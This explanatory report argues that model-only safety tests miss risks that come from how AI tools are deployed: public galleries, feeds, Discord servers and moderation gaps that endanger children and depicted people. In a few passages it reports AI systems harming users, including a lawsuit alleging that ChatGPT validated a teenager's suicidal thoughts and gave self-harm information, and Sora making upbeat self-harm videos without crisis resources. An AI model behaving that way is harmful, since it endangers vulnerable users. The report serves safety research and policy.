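# Risks to Vulnerable Users from Where AI Tools Are Deployed

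## What surrounds a model, and what a test of the model leaves out

An AI model is a trained system that turns a prompt into text, an image or a video. Few people use one on its own. They use it through a chatbot app, an image generator inside a social network, or a group chat where a bot draws pictures on request. Each of these places has its own features, default settings, users and moderators, which can make the same model more or less dangerous to a child, someone in a mental health crisis, or a person whose photograph a stranger has uploaded. Companies test their models for safety before release, but mostly by sending them prompts and judging the output, which gives the companies little information about the places where people will use the models.

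### One model, three ways in

People use a model through a product, which combines the model with standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters on inputs and outputs, and settings for things like age and memory. They reach the product through a deployment surface, meaning the app, site or server, along with its features, defaults, other users and moderation.

Suppose a 14-year-old uploads a photo of a classmate and asks an image model to draw her as a pig. In a private chat, only the 14-year-old sees the picture unless they share it. On a service with a public feed, the picture may be posted immediately with its prompt, and people who know the classmate can find it, copy it and make their own versions. On a community server, which is how Midjourney first offered its image generator through the group-chat app Discord, the picture appears in a channel where members see each other's requests.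 Someone there may laugh and ask for another, or send the 14-year-old a private message, and whether the picture comes down depends on who is moderating at the time. The model does the same thing in all three places, so a test that submits the prompt and judges the picture would give the same result for each.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some of their responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site. That change helps people who use claude.ai, but outside developers who connect to the same models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, don't get that prompt and have to supply their own protections.

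### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person whom a tool can harm more easily or more severely than it would the average adult user. Children are the clearest case. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) treats everyone under 18 as an at-risk user because their stage of development and social position expose them to more harm and leave them with little power over the people who design the technology. The paper opens with the case of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information related to self-harm.

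That boy was both a child and a person in crisis, and the two need separate attention. A crisis can come at any age and pass within weeks. A date of birth on a sign-up form will not reveal it, so a service that protects only its younger accounts will miss a suicidal adult.

Some of the people at risk are not users. Saha and colleagues describe a second case from 2025, in which Spanish police investigated a 17-year-old accused of using AI to make and sell fake nude images of 16 female classmates. The images then circulated online. Each of those girls is a depicted person, meaning someone who appears in an AI output and may never have used the tool. Age checks, parental controls and reminders to take a break all work through the user's account, so they can protect a depicted person only by restraining the user.

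### How a model-level test works

In a model-level test, the tester sends a set of prompts or conversations to the model and grades each output against a written policy. The grader may be a person but is now often another AI model. The result is a fraction, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused or the share of all responses that broke no rule.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, is a current example. OpenAI built its main test set from conversations that resemble difficult cases in real use, concentrating on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It therefore warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI ran these tests without system-level safeguards. It ran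 a separate set for users under 18 with its teen protections switched on. That set covers sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, self-harm, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

Anthropic likewise runs its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. This is sensible because one model may end up in thousands of products, and testing it on its own shows what they all start from. If a model reliably refuses to digitally undress a person in a photograph, it should refuse on a public feed as well as in a private chat. Tests of the model alone are also easy to repeat, which is part of why they are becoming official practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft US guide to running them.

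The test has one party asking and one model answering, so it leaves out anyone else who might see the exchange, encourage the request or approach the person making it. Each unsafe output also counts once, no matter how many people would have seen it. A service could therefore change its default from private to public without affecting its model's score.

The score also doesn't measure moderation. OpenAI has said that it sends the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. A test of the model alone cannot show whether that team catches what it should. Automated moderation is also worth checking. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the strongest system missed roughly one in three risky exchanges between young people and generative AI.

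Tests of a model only partly account for how long people use it. Anthropic's simplest self-harm tests consist of a single message with no earlier conversation, though its June 2026 safety report also covers longer exchanges. OpenAI's newer tests include conversations in which the danger is not apparent from any single message. These tests are an improvement, but they are still much shorter than a teenager's nightly conversations with the same character over four months.

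A test of a model can also leave out who reads the answer. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and money advice from three leading models and had another AI model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. The grader rated each answer first for a generic user, then again with a profile of a particular person. For highly vulnerable people, meaning those with several problems at once such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, the average rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Giving the models up to five personal details in the question did not close the gap. The exact numbers depend on the grader, which the researchers did not check extensively against human experts, but the drop appeared for all three models and in both subjects.

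A single refusal rate for a whole system can likewise hide where risk is concentrated. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of prompts about domestic abuse, found that four of six systems refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, and that the remaining risk clustered around particular kinds of relationship. A refusal rate also leaves out what the user does next, which may be to try a more permissive service.

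A model's test results can differ depending on whether the tester uses the product or the API. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the ChatGPT website and the API, three times each, with web search on and off. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, the model without search answered 85.9% correctly through the website and 88.5% through the API. With search on, it did better through the website, at 84.4% against 80.6%.

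Those gaps are modest, and picking the right option in a quiz is very different from handling a child in distress. The paper also draws a strong conclusion from refusals that appeared in some runs but not others, but six refusals in 4,812 responses are too few to support it. The narrower finding, that answers differed more often between the two routes than between repeat runs of either one, is better supported. The API is therefore an imperfect stand-in for the website even when no other user is involved. The format of the question also matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

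### Four kinds of online risk to children

Researchers studying children's internet use had to account for the surrounding service long before chatbots. *The 4Cs* (Livingstone and Stoilova, 2021) sorts online risks by the child's role in them. It extends a 2009 scheme that had only the first three of the four kinds. The AI examples in the table are this report's own illustrations.

| Kind of risk | The child's position | An example with AI |
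|---|---|---|
| Content | Sees or seeks out potentially harmful material | A chatbot gives a 13-year-old a starvation diet |
| Contact | Experiences a potentially harmful approach that an adult begins | An adult watches a shared image channel, works out which members are children, and messages one |
| Conduct | Witnesses, joins in or suffers harmful behaviour, usually among peers | Pupils make fake nude images of a classmate and pass them round |
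| Contract | Is party to, or exploited by, harmful terms or commercial interests | A companion app's terms let the company reuse what a child confides |

The scheme is in everyday use. *The 4 Cs of online safety* (Govender, November 2026), a guide for schools from the British child-protection charity NSPCC, explains that the statutory guidance for schools in England uses the same four groups but calls the last one "commerce". The EU programme Better Internet for Kids stresses that children can be perpetrators as well as targets, as in the Spanish case.

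A model-level test mainly measures content risk. It covers part of conduct risk, since a model that refuses to make a fake image blocks one way of causing harm. It barely covers contact and contract risks, where the danger comes from a stranger's message or from terms of service, and the model's output may be harmless.

Chatbots are hard to place in these categories. A companion character that begins a sexual conversation with a child behaves much like the adult in the contact row, but no adult has to be involved at that moment. Livingstone and Stoilova partly allow for this by describing risk as arising between the child and other agents online, including automated ones. They also expect the categories to overlap. The fake nude, for example, is a conduct risk for the pupils who make it and a content risk for the younger child who comes across it. Privacy is a concern in all four categories.

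Their distinction between risk and harm is even more directly relevant to deployment. Risk is the probability of harm. Whether harm follows depends on the child, the child's circumstances, and how people design and run the digital environment. Their examples of this last factor include privacy settings, moderation and access to helplines, which are all part of the deployment surface.

### Three layers of evaluation

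*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to bring these surroundings into AI safety testing. The team, all at Google DeepMind, drew on safety engineering, where specialists had learned that checking each part of a complex system separately does not establish that the whole is safe. They proposed evaluating AI at three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, and includes nearly everything a model-level test measures. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system or encounter its outputs in a particular application. The systemic impact layer covers effects on the wider structures around the system, from a single clinic to a national economy.

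They use misinformation as an example. A capability test can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and on whether the application labels the material as AI-made, which the second layer covers. Damage to public trust in the media would show up only at the third layer. They call capability testing "critical, but insufficient", and they say evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

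The team surveyed the evaluations it knew of up to October 2023 and found few at the second and third layers. Three quarters of all the evaluations dealt with text, four dealt with audio, and none dealt with video.

The layers fit the risks of shared services imperfectly. A public feed that shows a child other people's images falls under human interaction, since the child sees outputs without asking for them. An adult who finds a child through an image channel is harder to place, because the adult may never use the model. A community server could count as a small system at the third layer, but an evaluator who associates that layer with elections and labour markets would probably overlook it.

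Later researchers have mostly used the framework to justify their own extensions of it. Kempermann and colleagues cite it to argue for testing against profiles of particular users, and Encarnación and colleagues cite it to argue for testing through the chat website. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, use the layers to tell a history of language technology in which evaluation moved from components to users and then to society. None of these researchers measures what strangers, feeds or moderators add.

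Other recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Beyond Her* (2026), on role-play companions, points out that model companies rarely check how a chatbot's safety varies with the persona it plays. It recommends that they test a broad range of personas, and that companion platforms evaluate the choices only they control. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025), an opinion piece, argues more generally for governing "safe ecosystems". Its main examples are recommendation feeds and hiring software.

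Testing the finished application instead of the model closes some of the gap, but *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that such audits usually cover only the uses the developer intended, and may miss what happens when the application interacts with systems the developer does not control. Evidence is even scarcer for young people. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of children and AI and found that most of the protections proposed remained proposals. When researchers did evaluate a protection, they often measured whether the component worked, not whether it made children safer. A study of 1,331 incidents offers some numbers on how much of the recorded harm arises outside the model.

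## Seeing what other users generate: shared galleries and feeds

In a private chat with an image generator, a user sees the pictures they asked for and occasionally something worse that the model made by mistake. A shared gallery or feed exposes them to far more of the same model's output because it also shows what other users requested. A 13-year-old who would never request a picture of a mutilated body can come across one that a stranger requested.

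### Midjourney's channels and public gallery

Midjourney, a paid image generator with a minimum age of 13, started on Discord, where communities divide their servers into channels. According to *Midjourney*, a guide for families from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, a member types "/imagine" and a description, such as a waterfall with fish. A bot (an automated account) makes the images and posts them in the chat, where everyone in the channel can see them. If the member asks for variations, those also appear in the chat.

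In an older Discord guide, which survives in an unofficial copy called *Midjourney Documentations*, Midjourney suggested that subscribers switch to direct messages if the #general or #newbie channels were moving too fast. People waiting for their own images in those channels would also see whatever other users had requested. Discord filters images for teenagers, but in server channels it blurs flagged images instead of blocking them.

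Moving to a direct message gets a Midjourney user away from the crowd, but it doesn't make their own pictures private. By default, any image or video can appear on the Explore page, a public gallery on Midjourney's website. Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private* confirms that this includes images from private Discord servers and from direct messages with the bot. The company calls this an "open-by-default community". Other users can remix what they find or make variations of it. They can also see the prompts, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms.

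Suppose a 14-year-old opens a direct message with the bot and asks for a picture of how ugly she feels before a school dance. She has good reason to think the exchange is private, but by default, strangers may be able to find both the picture and the sentence she typed.

Only Midjourney's Pro and Mega subscription plans include Stealth mode, which keeps a user's creations off the public parts of the website. Midjourney's *Stealth Mode* lists gaps in the setting. Anything a user makes in a public Discord channel stays visible to the people in that channel. Switching Stealth on affects only future prompts, so a subscriber who upgrades must hide older pictures by hand. Putting a picture in the trash doesn't reliably hide it, since it may still appear on the Explore page or through its web address.

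Midjourney now lets people type their prompts on its website, where they can work on their own Create page without strangers' requests appearing alongside. Working there also means strangers can't use the Discord channel to start a conversation with them. However, images are still public by default. An older version of the Midjourney help page listed images from the web app among those that everyone could see, and under the current guidance, users still need to turn on Stealth if they want privacy on the Create page. The Explore page is on the same website, so a teenager who has never opened Discord can still browse other people's output.

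There is a good case for making prompts and pictures public, because beginners often do not know what to type and a gallery shows them which words produced which image. For *DiffusionDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 14 million images and 1.8 million different prompts from the public Discord server of another image generator, Stable Diffusion. They found people relying on stock terms such as "highly detailed" and "volumetric lighting", which a newcomer would be unlikely to guess.

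Openness also makes abuse visible. Wang and colleagues found evidence that people were using the model for misinformation and for pornography of people who had not consented. If those users had used private chats, only the company could have noticed.

Yet the same server also illustrates the drawback. It had strict rules against sexual and violent images, a filter that blurred the ones it detected, and human moderators, but the researchers still found such images that both the filter and the moderators had missed.

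Galleries can provide these benefits without publishing a child's direct messages. Beginners can learn from pictures that people choose to share. Researchers can study misuse without knowing who typed what. Wang and colleagues replaced usernames with codes in their published dataset because some prompts might contain sensitive information, and they provided a form for having images removed. Making images public by default gives Midjourney a larger gallery than an opt-in would, but that is a weak reason to charge people for privacy, especially 13-year-olds.

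### How exposure grows with scrolling

A simple calculation shows why the number of outputs a person views matters so much:

unwanted outputs seen = outputs viewed × share that are harmful × share that moderation misses

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of outputs are harmful and there is no moderation, so the last term is 1. A teenager who views 20 of their own outputs would see 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 harmful ones on average, or one for every 50 such teenagers. If the teenager also scrolls past 2,000 outputs from other people, the average rises to about 2. If harmful outputs occur independently, the chance of seeing at least one rises from about 2% to about 86%.

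That example assumes that both sets of outputs have the same harmful share, which is unlikely because other users ask for different things. Some are adults making pictures for adults, and a few are trying to get the most shocking result they can. The table keeps the number of other people's outputs at 2,000 and varies the harmful share, first with no moderation and then with a filter that catches half of the harmful outputs.

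| Harmful share of other users' outputs | Harmful outputs seen, no moderation | Harmful outputs seen, filter catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 100 | 50 |

Halving is a modest gain when the other two terms can vary by factors of ten or a hundred. A filter would have to catch 99% of the harmful material to bring the scrolling teenager's figure down from 2 to 0.02, the level for 20 unmoderated outputs they generated themselves. If the harmful share were 1%, the filter would have to catch 99.9%.

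The share of harmful images on a service can also change over time. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied more than 40 million images on CivitAI, a site where people share customised image models and the pictures they make with them. The proportion that the site classed as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of 2024.

Using 80% as the harmful share in the formula would be wrong, because much of that material may be unobjectionable for an adult and automated classifiers are more likely to mislabel pictures of women as explicit. The available models also changed over those two years, so the community's tastes are not the only possible cause. Still, a safety estimate from the gallery's first month would have been badly out of date by the end.

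Wagner and Cetinic cite earlier research in which sexual and other adult-rated images on CivitAI drew more engagement than the rest. A gallery that ranks images by popularity would therefore show visitors a larger share of adult-rated images than it holds overall.

The share of harmful content in real AI gallery feeds is hard to estimate, but there are figures for ordinary video apps. For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) set up TikTok, YouTube and Instagram accounts for simulated 13- and 18-year-olds and classified 3,000 recommended videos by hand. Between 7.8% and 15% of the videos on the 13-year-olds' accounts were harmful, compared with 4.7% to 8.3% on the 18-year-olds'. When a 13-year-old's YouTube account was used only for scrolling, the first harmful video appeared after about three minutes on average.

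Those percentages measure the harmful videos left after the platforms' moderation, so they stand in for the product of the formula's last two terms. At 7.8%, someone who watched 2,000 videos would see 156 harmful ones. The study used only two accounts for each combination of age, platform and way of browsing, and most of the harm it recorded was of low severity, so 156 is not a reliable forecast for an AI gallery. But the result does cast doubt on the assumption that giving a service a child's true age leads to a cleaner feed.

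The formula counts outputs without weighting them by severity, so a crude cartoon of a suicide adds as much to the total as a realistic video of one. It also measures risk rather than harm, as Livingstone and Stoilova define those terms.

### Sora and ChatGPT: one company, two ratings

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making short AI videos and sharing them on a feed, along with Sora 2, the new model behind it. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) described the launch as part of a broader push to make AI social. Meta had announced Vibes, its own app for sharing AI videos, a week earlier.

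Three weeks after the launch, Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, published assessments of ChatGPT and Sora together. It rated the risk to teenagers "High" for ChatGPT and "Unacceptable" for Sora. ChatGPT's alerts to parents about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late, and its safeguards weakened in long conversations. Common Sense Media still considered ChatGPT useful for learning and creativity, but advised teenagers not to use Sora at all.

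One of its main objections was to Sora's likeness feature, "cameos". Users who uploaded their face and voice could appear in AI-generated videos. They could also share their cameo so that other people could put them in new videos or remix existing ones. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) described the protections. Users decided who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even other people's drafts.

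These are substantial controls, but a teenager who gave a friend access did not approve each scene in advance, so the friend could make something humiliating before the teenager saw it. Common Sense Media also found the measures against downloading easy to get around. Once a copy had reached a school group chat, deleting the original in Sora would not have helped much.

Sora gave parents few controls. They could choose a non-personalised feed, limit continuous scrolling and control direct messages. According to Common Sense Media, they could not see what their child was making, check who had access to the child's cameo, or get an alert about worrying material. ChatGPT's parental controls did include alerts, along with limits on sensitive content and hours of use. Sora also had some protections for teenagers that applied automatically. Adults could not start a conversation with a teenager,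 and the app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults.

The gap between the two ratings does not measure what a social feed adds, because the products differed in too many other ways. Sora made realistic video, while ChatGPT mostly produced text. Common Sense Media judged Sora's safety systems significantly weaker than ChatGPT's, even on teenagers' accounts. It found that Sora would make videos about suicidal thoughts or eating disorders in a cheerful style and offer no crisis resources. Those complaints are about outputs and would also apply to a private video generator. The complaints about cameos and remixing do concern the service around the model. The findings in the announcement did not include harmful recommendations on the feed.

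The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested its filters before launch by running thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden material through a version of the model without the usual restraints. The filters blocked between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of the unsafe output.

A miss rate of 4.9% matters more on a feed than in a private tool because people scroll past so many videos. If 1% of what Sora's users tried to make was violent or gory, someone who watched 2,000 of the resulting videos would see about one that the filters had missed (2,000 × 0.01 × 0.049). Someone who watched only 20 would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. The real figures could be better or worse. OpenAI's test prompts were deliberately difficult, and it applied stricter thresholds to the feed than to videos that stayed private. It also intended the whole public feed to be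 suitable for teenagers, whatever the viewer's age.

A test by the campaign group Ekō comes closer to separating what an app lets users generate from what its feed shows them. In Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025), researchers used accounts registered to teenagers to generate 22 harmful videos, including school-shooting role plays and a young girl snorting drugs. Within minutes of sign-up, the app also recommended antisemitic caricatures, racist memes and violent animations to the accounts. Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings* reports that the four accounts were registered as 13- and 14-year-olds, and that the recommendations appeared even if an account generated nothing.

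Ekō was campaigning against OpenAI's handling of child safety. It also did not publish how many prompts its researchers tried or how many recommended videos they watched, so its findings can't be converted into rates. Twenty-two successes would be compatible with OpenAI's figures if the researchers made several hundred attempts, but would indicate a serious failure if they made 25. The test does establish that both routes existed in November 2025, and that a 13-year-old with a new account could be shown harmful videos without asking for any.

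Exposure depends on the filter and the feed together, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them by percentage. Everything on Sora's feed came from Sora, so each of those caricatures had passed the checks at creation and then the checks on the feed. A perfect filter would have left nothing harmful to recommend, but without the feed, a harmful video that got past the filter would usually have reached only the person who typed the prompt and anyone they sent it to.

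The two failures affect different teenagers. Weak filters were enough to endanger a boy who was already looking for videos about self-harm. A girl who opened the app to watch talking dogs saw strangulation videos made by other people because the feed showed them to her. Fortune (2025) cited reporting by the news site 404 Media on a flood of Sora-made videos of women being strangled. Better filters would only partly solve the further problem of cameos, since a video can pass a classifier and still be cruel to the classmate in it. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that some kinds of misuse depend on context and need more information to judge.

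In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), OpenAI said the feed was meant to "help people learn what's possible" and inspire them to create. It also pointed out that, because every post was made within Sora, it could block harmful material before anyone posted it. An ordinary social network does not control the cameras and editing software its users choose. This is a fair point in favour of AI-only feeds, but the benefit depends on the filters, and Ekō's accounts were shown plenty of harmful material that the filters had let through.

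The feed chose videos based on a user's behaviour in the app, and OpenAI said it might also use their ChatGPT history unless they turned this off. What a teenager had confided to ChatGPT in private could therefore affect what they saw in a social feed.

At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of images showing realistic people. It had relaxed this rule by 23 March 2026, when *Creating with Sora safely* said users could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to cameos, which it had renamed "characters", and stricter limits still if the person looked young. Even so, someone who had never opened Sora could now appear in a video based on another user's word that they had consented.

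The next day OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. It shut the website and app on 26 April 2026 and set the API to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would focus on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT. The closure ended the risks on that app, but OpenAI's stated reasons were commercial and technical, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI had concluded the feed was unsafe for children.

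### Private prompts on Meta AI's public feed

On a shared service, strangers may also see what a user generates. Midjourney's default setting lets them see a user's pictures and prompts. People can reveal much more when conversations are public too, as happened with Meta in 2025.

In April 2025, Meta released a standalone app for its chatbot, Meta AI, with a Discover feed that it described as "A place to share and explore how others are using AI" (quoted in The Week, 2025). The reasoning is much like OpenAI's for Sora: people learn what a tool can do by watching others use it. Within about a week of the release, Fast Company Middle East's *Meta’s AI social feed is a privacy disaster waiting to happen* warned that questions about an embarrassing rash or a failing marriage could end up in front of anyone scrolling.

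By June, people were finding confessions, medical information and legal problems on the feed, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025), which said some users seemed to think the Share button saved a chat privately. Thurrott (2025) reported that others had exposed tax records and home addresses. Fox News described posts with audio clips and some with pleas such as "keep this private". Posts showed the user's profile information and picture, and users who signed in with a public Instagram account were easier to identify.

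Unlike Midjourney, Meta did not publish conversations by default. Meta said that nothing went on the feed unless the user chose to post it, and that posting took several steps. That was true in a narrow sense, but a person who thinks "Share" means "save" has not chosen to make their illness public. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet privacy, blamed the design. Its June petition, *Meta* (2025), said the app lacked the familiar signs that Meta's other apps use to show when a post is public.

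No one has published a count of how many posts were accidental, and some of the strangest may have been jokes. The pleas for privacy are the best evidence that at least some people had misunderstood. One investor who drew attention to the feed had the impression from scrolling that almost everyone on it was a baby boomer. The people at risk from a confusing button may be older adults, whom protections for teenagers would not cover. Anyone asking a chatbot about an illness or a divorce may also be too distressed to notice a label they would normally see.

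Testing the model would not have revealed this problem. Even if Meta AI had answered a question about a rash accurately and kindly, the person who asked would still have been exposed. Better answers might have made the exposure worse by encouraging people to confide more.

Meta responded with a warning. According to CPO Magazine, users who tapped Share now saw a notice that their prompts could become public and had to press a second button, "Post to feed". The notice told them to avoid sharing personal or sensitive information. In mid-June, Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* (2025) relayed a report that the feed no longer seemed to feature as many text conversations, only AI-generated images and video. It was unclear whether that change was permanent. A setting under "Data & Privacy" let users make all their earlier posts visible only to themselves.

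By early July more than 10,000 people had signed the petition, and the Mozilla Foundation said Meta had been in touch. The second button is a sensible fix for people who misread the first. Removing text conversations from the feed would protect more of them, because it doesn't rely on a worried person reading a warning. Both changes came after the earliest users' conversations had already been public, in some cases for weeks, and hiding a post doesn't remove existing screenshots.

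## Strangers and moderators on community servers

A stranger who finds a teenager's picture in a public gallery can view, copy or remix it. On a community server, the stranger can also message the teenager. If a bot on the server produces something harmful, the person it hurts may have to work out which of four parties can address it.

### What joining a server adds

Anyone can create a Discord server, set its rules and appoint moderators, who are usually volunteers. Midjourney's bot works in the company's official server, and eSafety notes that people can also add it to their own servers. A 13-year-old may therefore use the same bot in a server run by Midjourney or in one run by a stranger.

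Once the 13-year-old joins a server, other people can usually find the account in the member list. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2025), which sued Discord that April, alleged that a malicious user could exchange private messages with a child just by joining the same community server, which might have over a million members. Discord disclosed this default in a guide for parents that was still online in October 2025, which explained that "anyone in that server can send them a DM" (direct message) unless the teenager switched the setting off.

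Requests posted in a bot's channel also give strangers a reason to message the people who post them. Someone who asks for a picture of "my dog in heaven, he died today" has told everyone in the channel that they are grieving, and a stranger can easily start a private conversation with a kind message about the dog.

Members can also post invitations to other servers. The linked server may have no active moderators, or the person who posted the invitation may own it.

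Adults and minors share a server's channels unless the owner limits those channels to adults. Discord doesn't show a user's age group to other members. This stops adults from looking up which accounts belong to children, but volunteer moderators also can't tell whether a member who is getting a lot of attention is a minor.

Telegram, a messaging app, has a similar structure. Its groups can hold up to 200,000 people, owners appoint their own administrators, and a bot can answer in front of the whole group. Users can also chat privately with most bots without joining a group, which avoids strangers but leaves no moderator to notice a problem.

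### Discord's settings for teenagers

For years, Discord relied on the date of birth that people typed when they signed up. Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general, complained that "Discord will take any 8-year-old's word for it" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Discord introduced age assurance (any method of checking or estimating a user's age) in the UK and Australia during 2025. From 9 December 2025, every account in Australia had teenage settings, and adults could lift most of them by submitting an identity document or a video selfie that software used to estimate their age (Discord, *Introducing New Teen-By-Default Experience for Australian Users*, 2025).

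On 9 February 2026 Discord announced that it would extend its age checks worldwide from early March. Two weeks later, after users objected, it postponed the expansion to the second half of the year (Discord, 2026). In the meantime it introduced the checks in Brazil and Texas, and it began the global launch in the week of 22 September.

Discord's current system does not ask most users to confirm their age. Discord estimates their age group from signals such as how long the account has existed and what kinds of servers it belongs to, and says it does not look at their messages. It places each account in an adult, teen or unconfirmed group. New accounts start as unconfirmed, without access to adult content. Adults the system has not recognised can confirm their age by, for example, using a credit card or letting Apple or Google share their age range. In the UK, Discord does not use the automatic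 estimate, so every account keeps the teenage settings until its owner confirms they are an adult.

As of October 2026, Discord's help page for UK users describes the default settings in detail. The company says these settings may vary slightly in other countries.

| What happens on the service | Default for a teenager | Can the teenager loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| A non-friend sends a direct message | It goes to a separate request inbox | Only by confirming they are an adult |
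| A non-friend sends an image that the filter flags | Discord blocks it | Only by confirming they are an adult |
| A friend sends a flagged image, or someone posts one in a channel | Discord blurs it | Only by confirming they are an adult |
| An unfamiliar person sends a friend request | A warning appears before the teenager accepts | No, and adults can't turn it off either |
| Other server members open the teenager's profile | Only friends see the full details | Yes, at any time |
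| A server, channel or bot command has an 18+ label | The teenager can't use it | Only by confirming they are an adult |

These settings are much better than the old ones. A man in an image-bot server can still write to a 14-year-old, but his message goes to a separate inbox, and Discord should block any explicit photo that its filter recognises.

Discord says its content filters scan only images and videos, not text, voice or calls. They would therefore not check a friendly first message with no picture attached. Discord does have separate alerts that warn teenagers about some potentially inappropriate messages.

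The warning on friend requests also has a gap. Discord counts someone as unfamiliar if they have no friend in common with the user and share no server of fewer than 200 members. A stranger from a huge image-bot server would set off the warning unless he first persuaded the 14-year-old to join his own 40-person server. Once she accepted his friend request, his messages would no longer go to the request inbox.

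Discord's protections for teenagers depend on it putting each account in the right age group. Discord says its estimates are as accurate as biometric methods allow, but some mistakes are inevitable. If a 13-year-old takes over an older brother's long-standing account, a system that considers how old the account is could classify them as an adult, and they would not get those protections.

### Following one complaint

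Suppose a hobbyist uses a large company's model, through its API, to run an image bot on a server with 3,000 members. One member uploads a photo of another member, a 15-year-old girl. The bot posts a sexualised picture of her in a channel, and she complains.

Each of the four parties sees a different part of what happened and can remove different things.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can remove |
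|---|---|---|
| Server moderators | The channels of their own server, but not members' private messages | The post, the member or the bot, from that server only |
| Bot developer | Requests to the bot and the bot's replies | The member's access to the bot |
| Discord's safety team | Reports from users, and the messages and accounts involved | Any post, account, bot or server on Discord |
| Model maker | Requests that arrive through the developer's account | The developer's access to the model |

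The girl will probably go to the moderators first, because she can find them. They have to apply the server's rules and Discord's Community Guidelines. A good moderator would delete the picture and ban the member within minutes, but the moderator might be asleep or be friends with the person who uploaded the photo.

Texas sued Discord in May 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the state alleges that the company leaves safety to volunteer moderators who get no training, pay or psychological support from Discord and have no real authority outside their own server.

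Even when a moderator responds quickly, the complaint can fail to reach Discord. Discord's guide for parents tells users to report a message by right-clicking or long-pressing on it. If a moderator has already deleted the message, the girl has lost the easiest way to report it to Discord. The moderator may think the matter is closed, while the member who made the picture carries on in another server. New Jersey also alleges that people whom Discord or a server has banned can come back with a new account.

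The bot's developer is contractually bound to follow Discord's Developer Policy, which took effect in July 2024 (Discord, 2024). Developers must not aim a bot at children under 13. Unless the bot has an age-restricted label, they must make sure it is suitable for everyone under 18. They must not enable the creation of illegal media, and Discord's examples include non-consensual pornography and content that harms children. They must also give users a way to report problems, review the reports and take "appropriate action".

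These are sensible rules, and the picture of the girl clearly breaks them. But the policy sets no deadline for dealing with a report, and its standard for general user support is only "commercially reasonable efforts". A hobbyist who built the bot over a weekend and then lost interest may not read the report for a month, while the bot keeps taking requests.

Discord's own safety team has the most power. Discord bans any sexual portrayal of children, "real or generated", and permanently removes users who post it. It reports illegal material and grooming to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. If the girl contacts this team while the message is still intact, she has a good chance of getting the picture taken down.

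Her chances would be worse if the picture were cruel but not sexual, because a reviewer who doesn't know her might not recognise the joke or her face. The reviewer may also have to work out who is responsible, since the bot's account posted the image but another member asked for it.

The model's maker is furthest from the girl and may not know that its model is running on Discord. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers they are responsible for making sure their users obey the law, including laws against child sexual abuse and exploitation. OpenAI forbids developers to use its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. It also advises them to think about possible misuse from the earliest stage, so that they don't have to add safeguards later.

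In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made safety policies that developers can use to protect teenagers. They cover graphic violence and sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role play, and age-restricted goods. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered them as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and that the policies do not include all of the company's internal safeguards.

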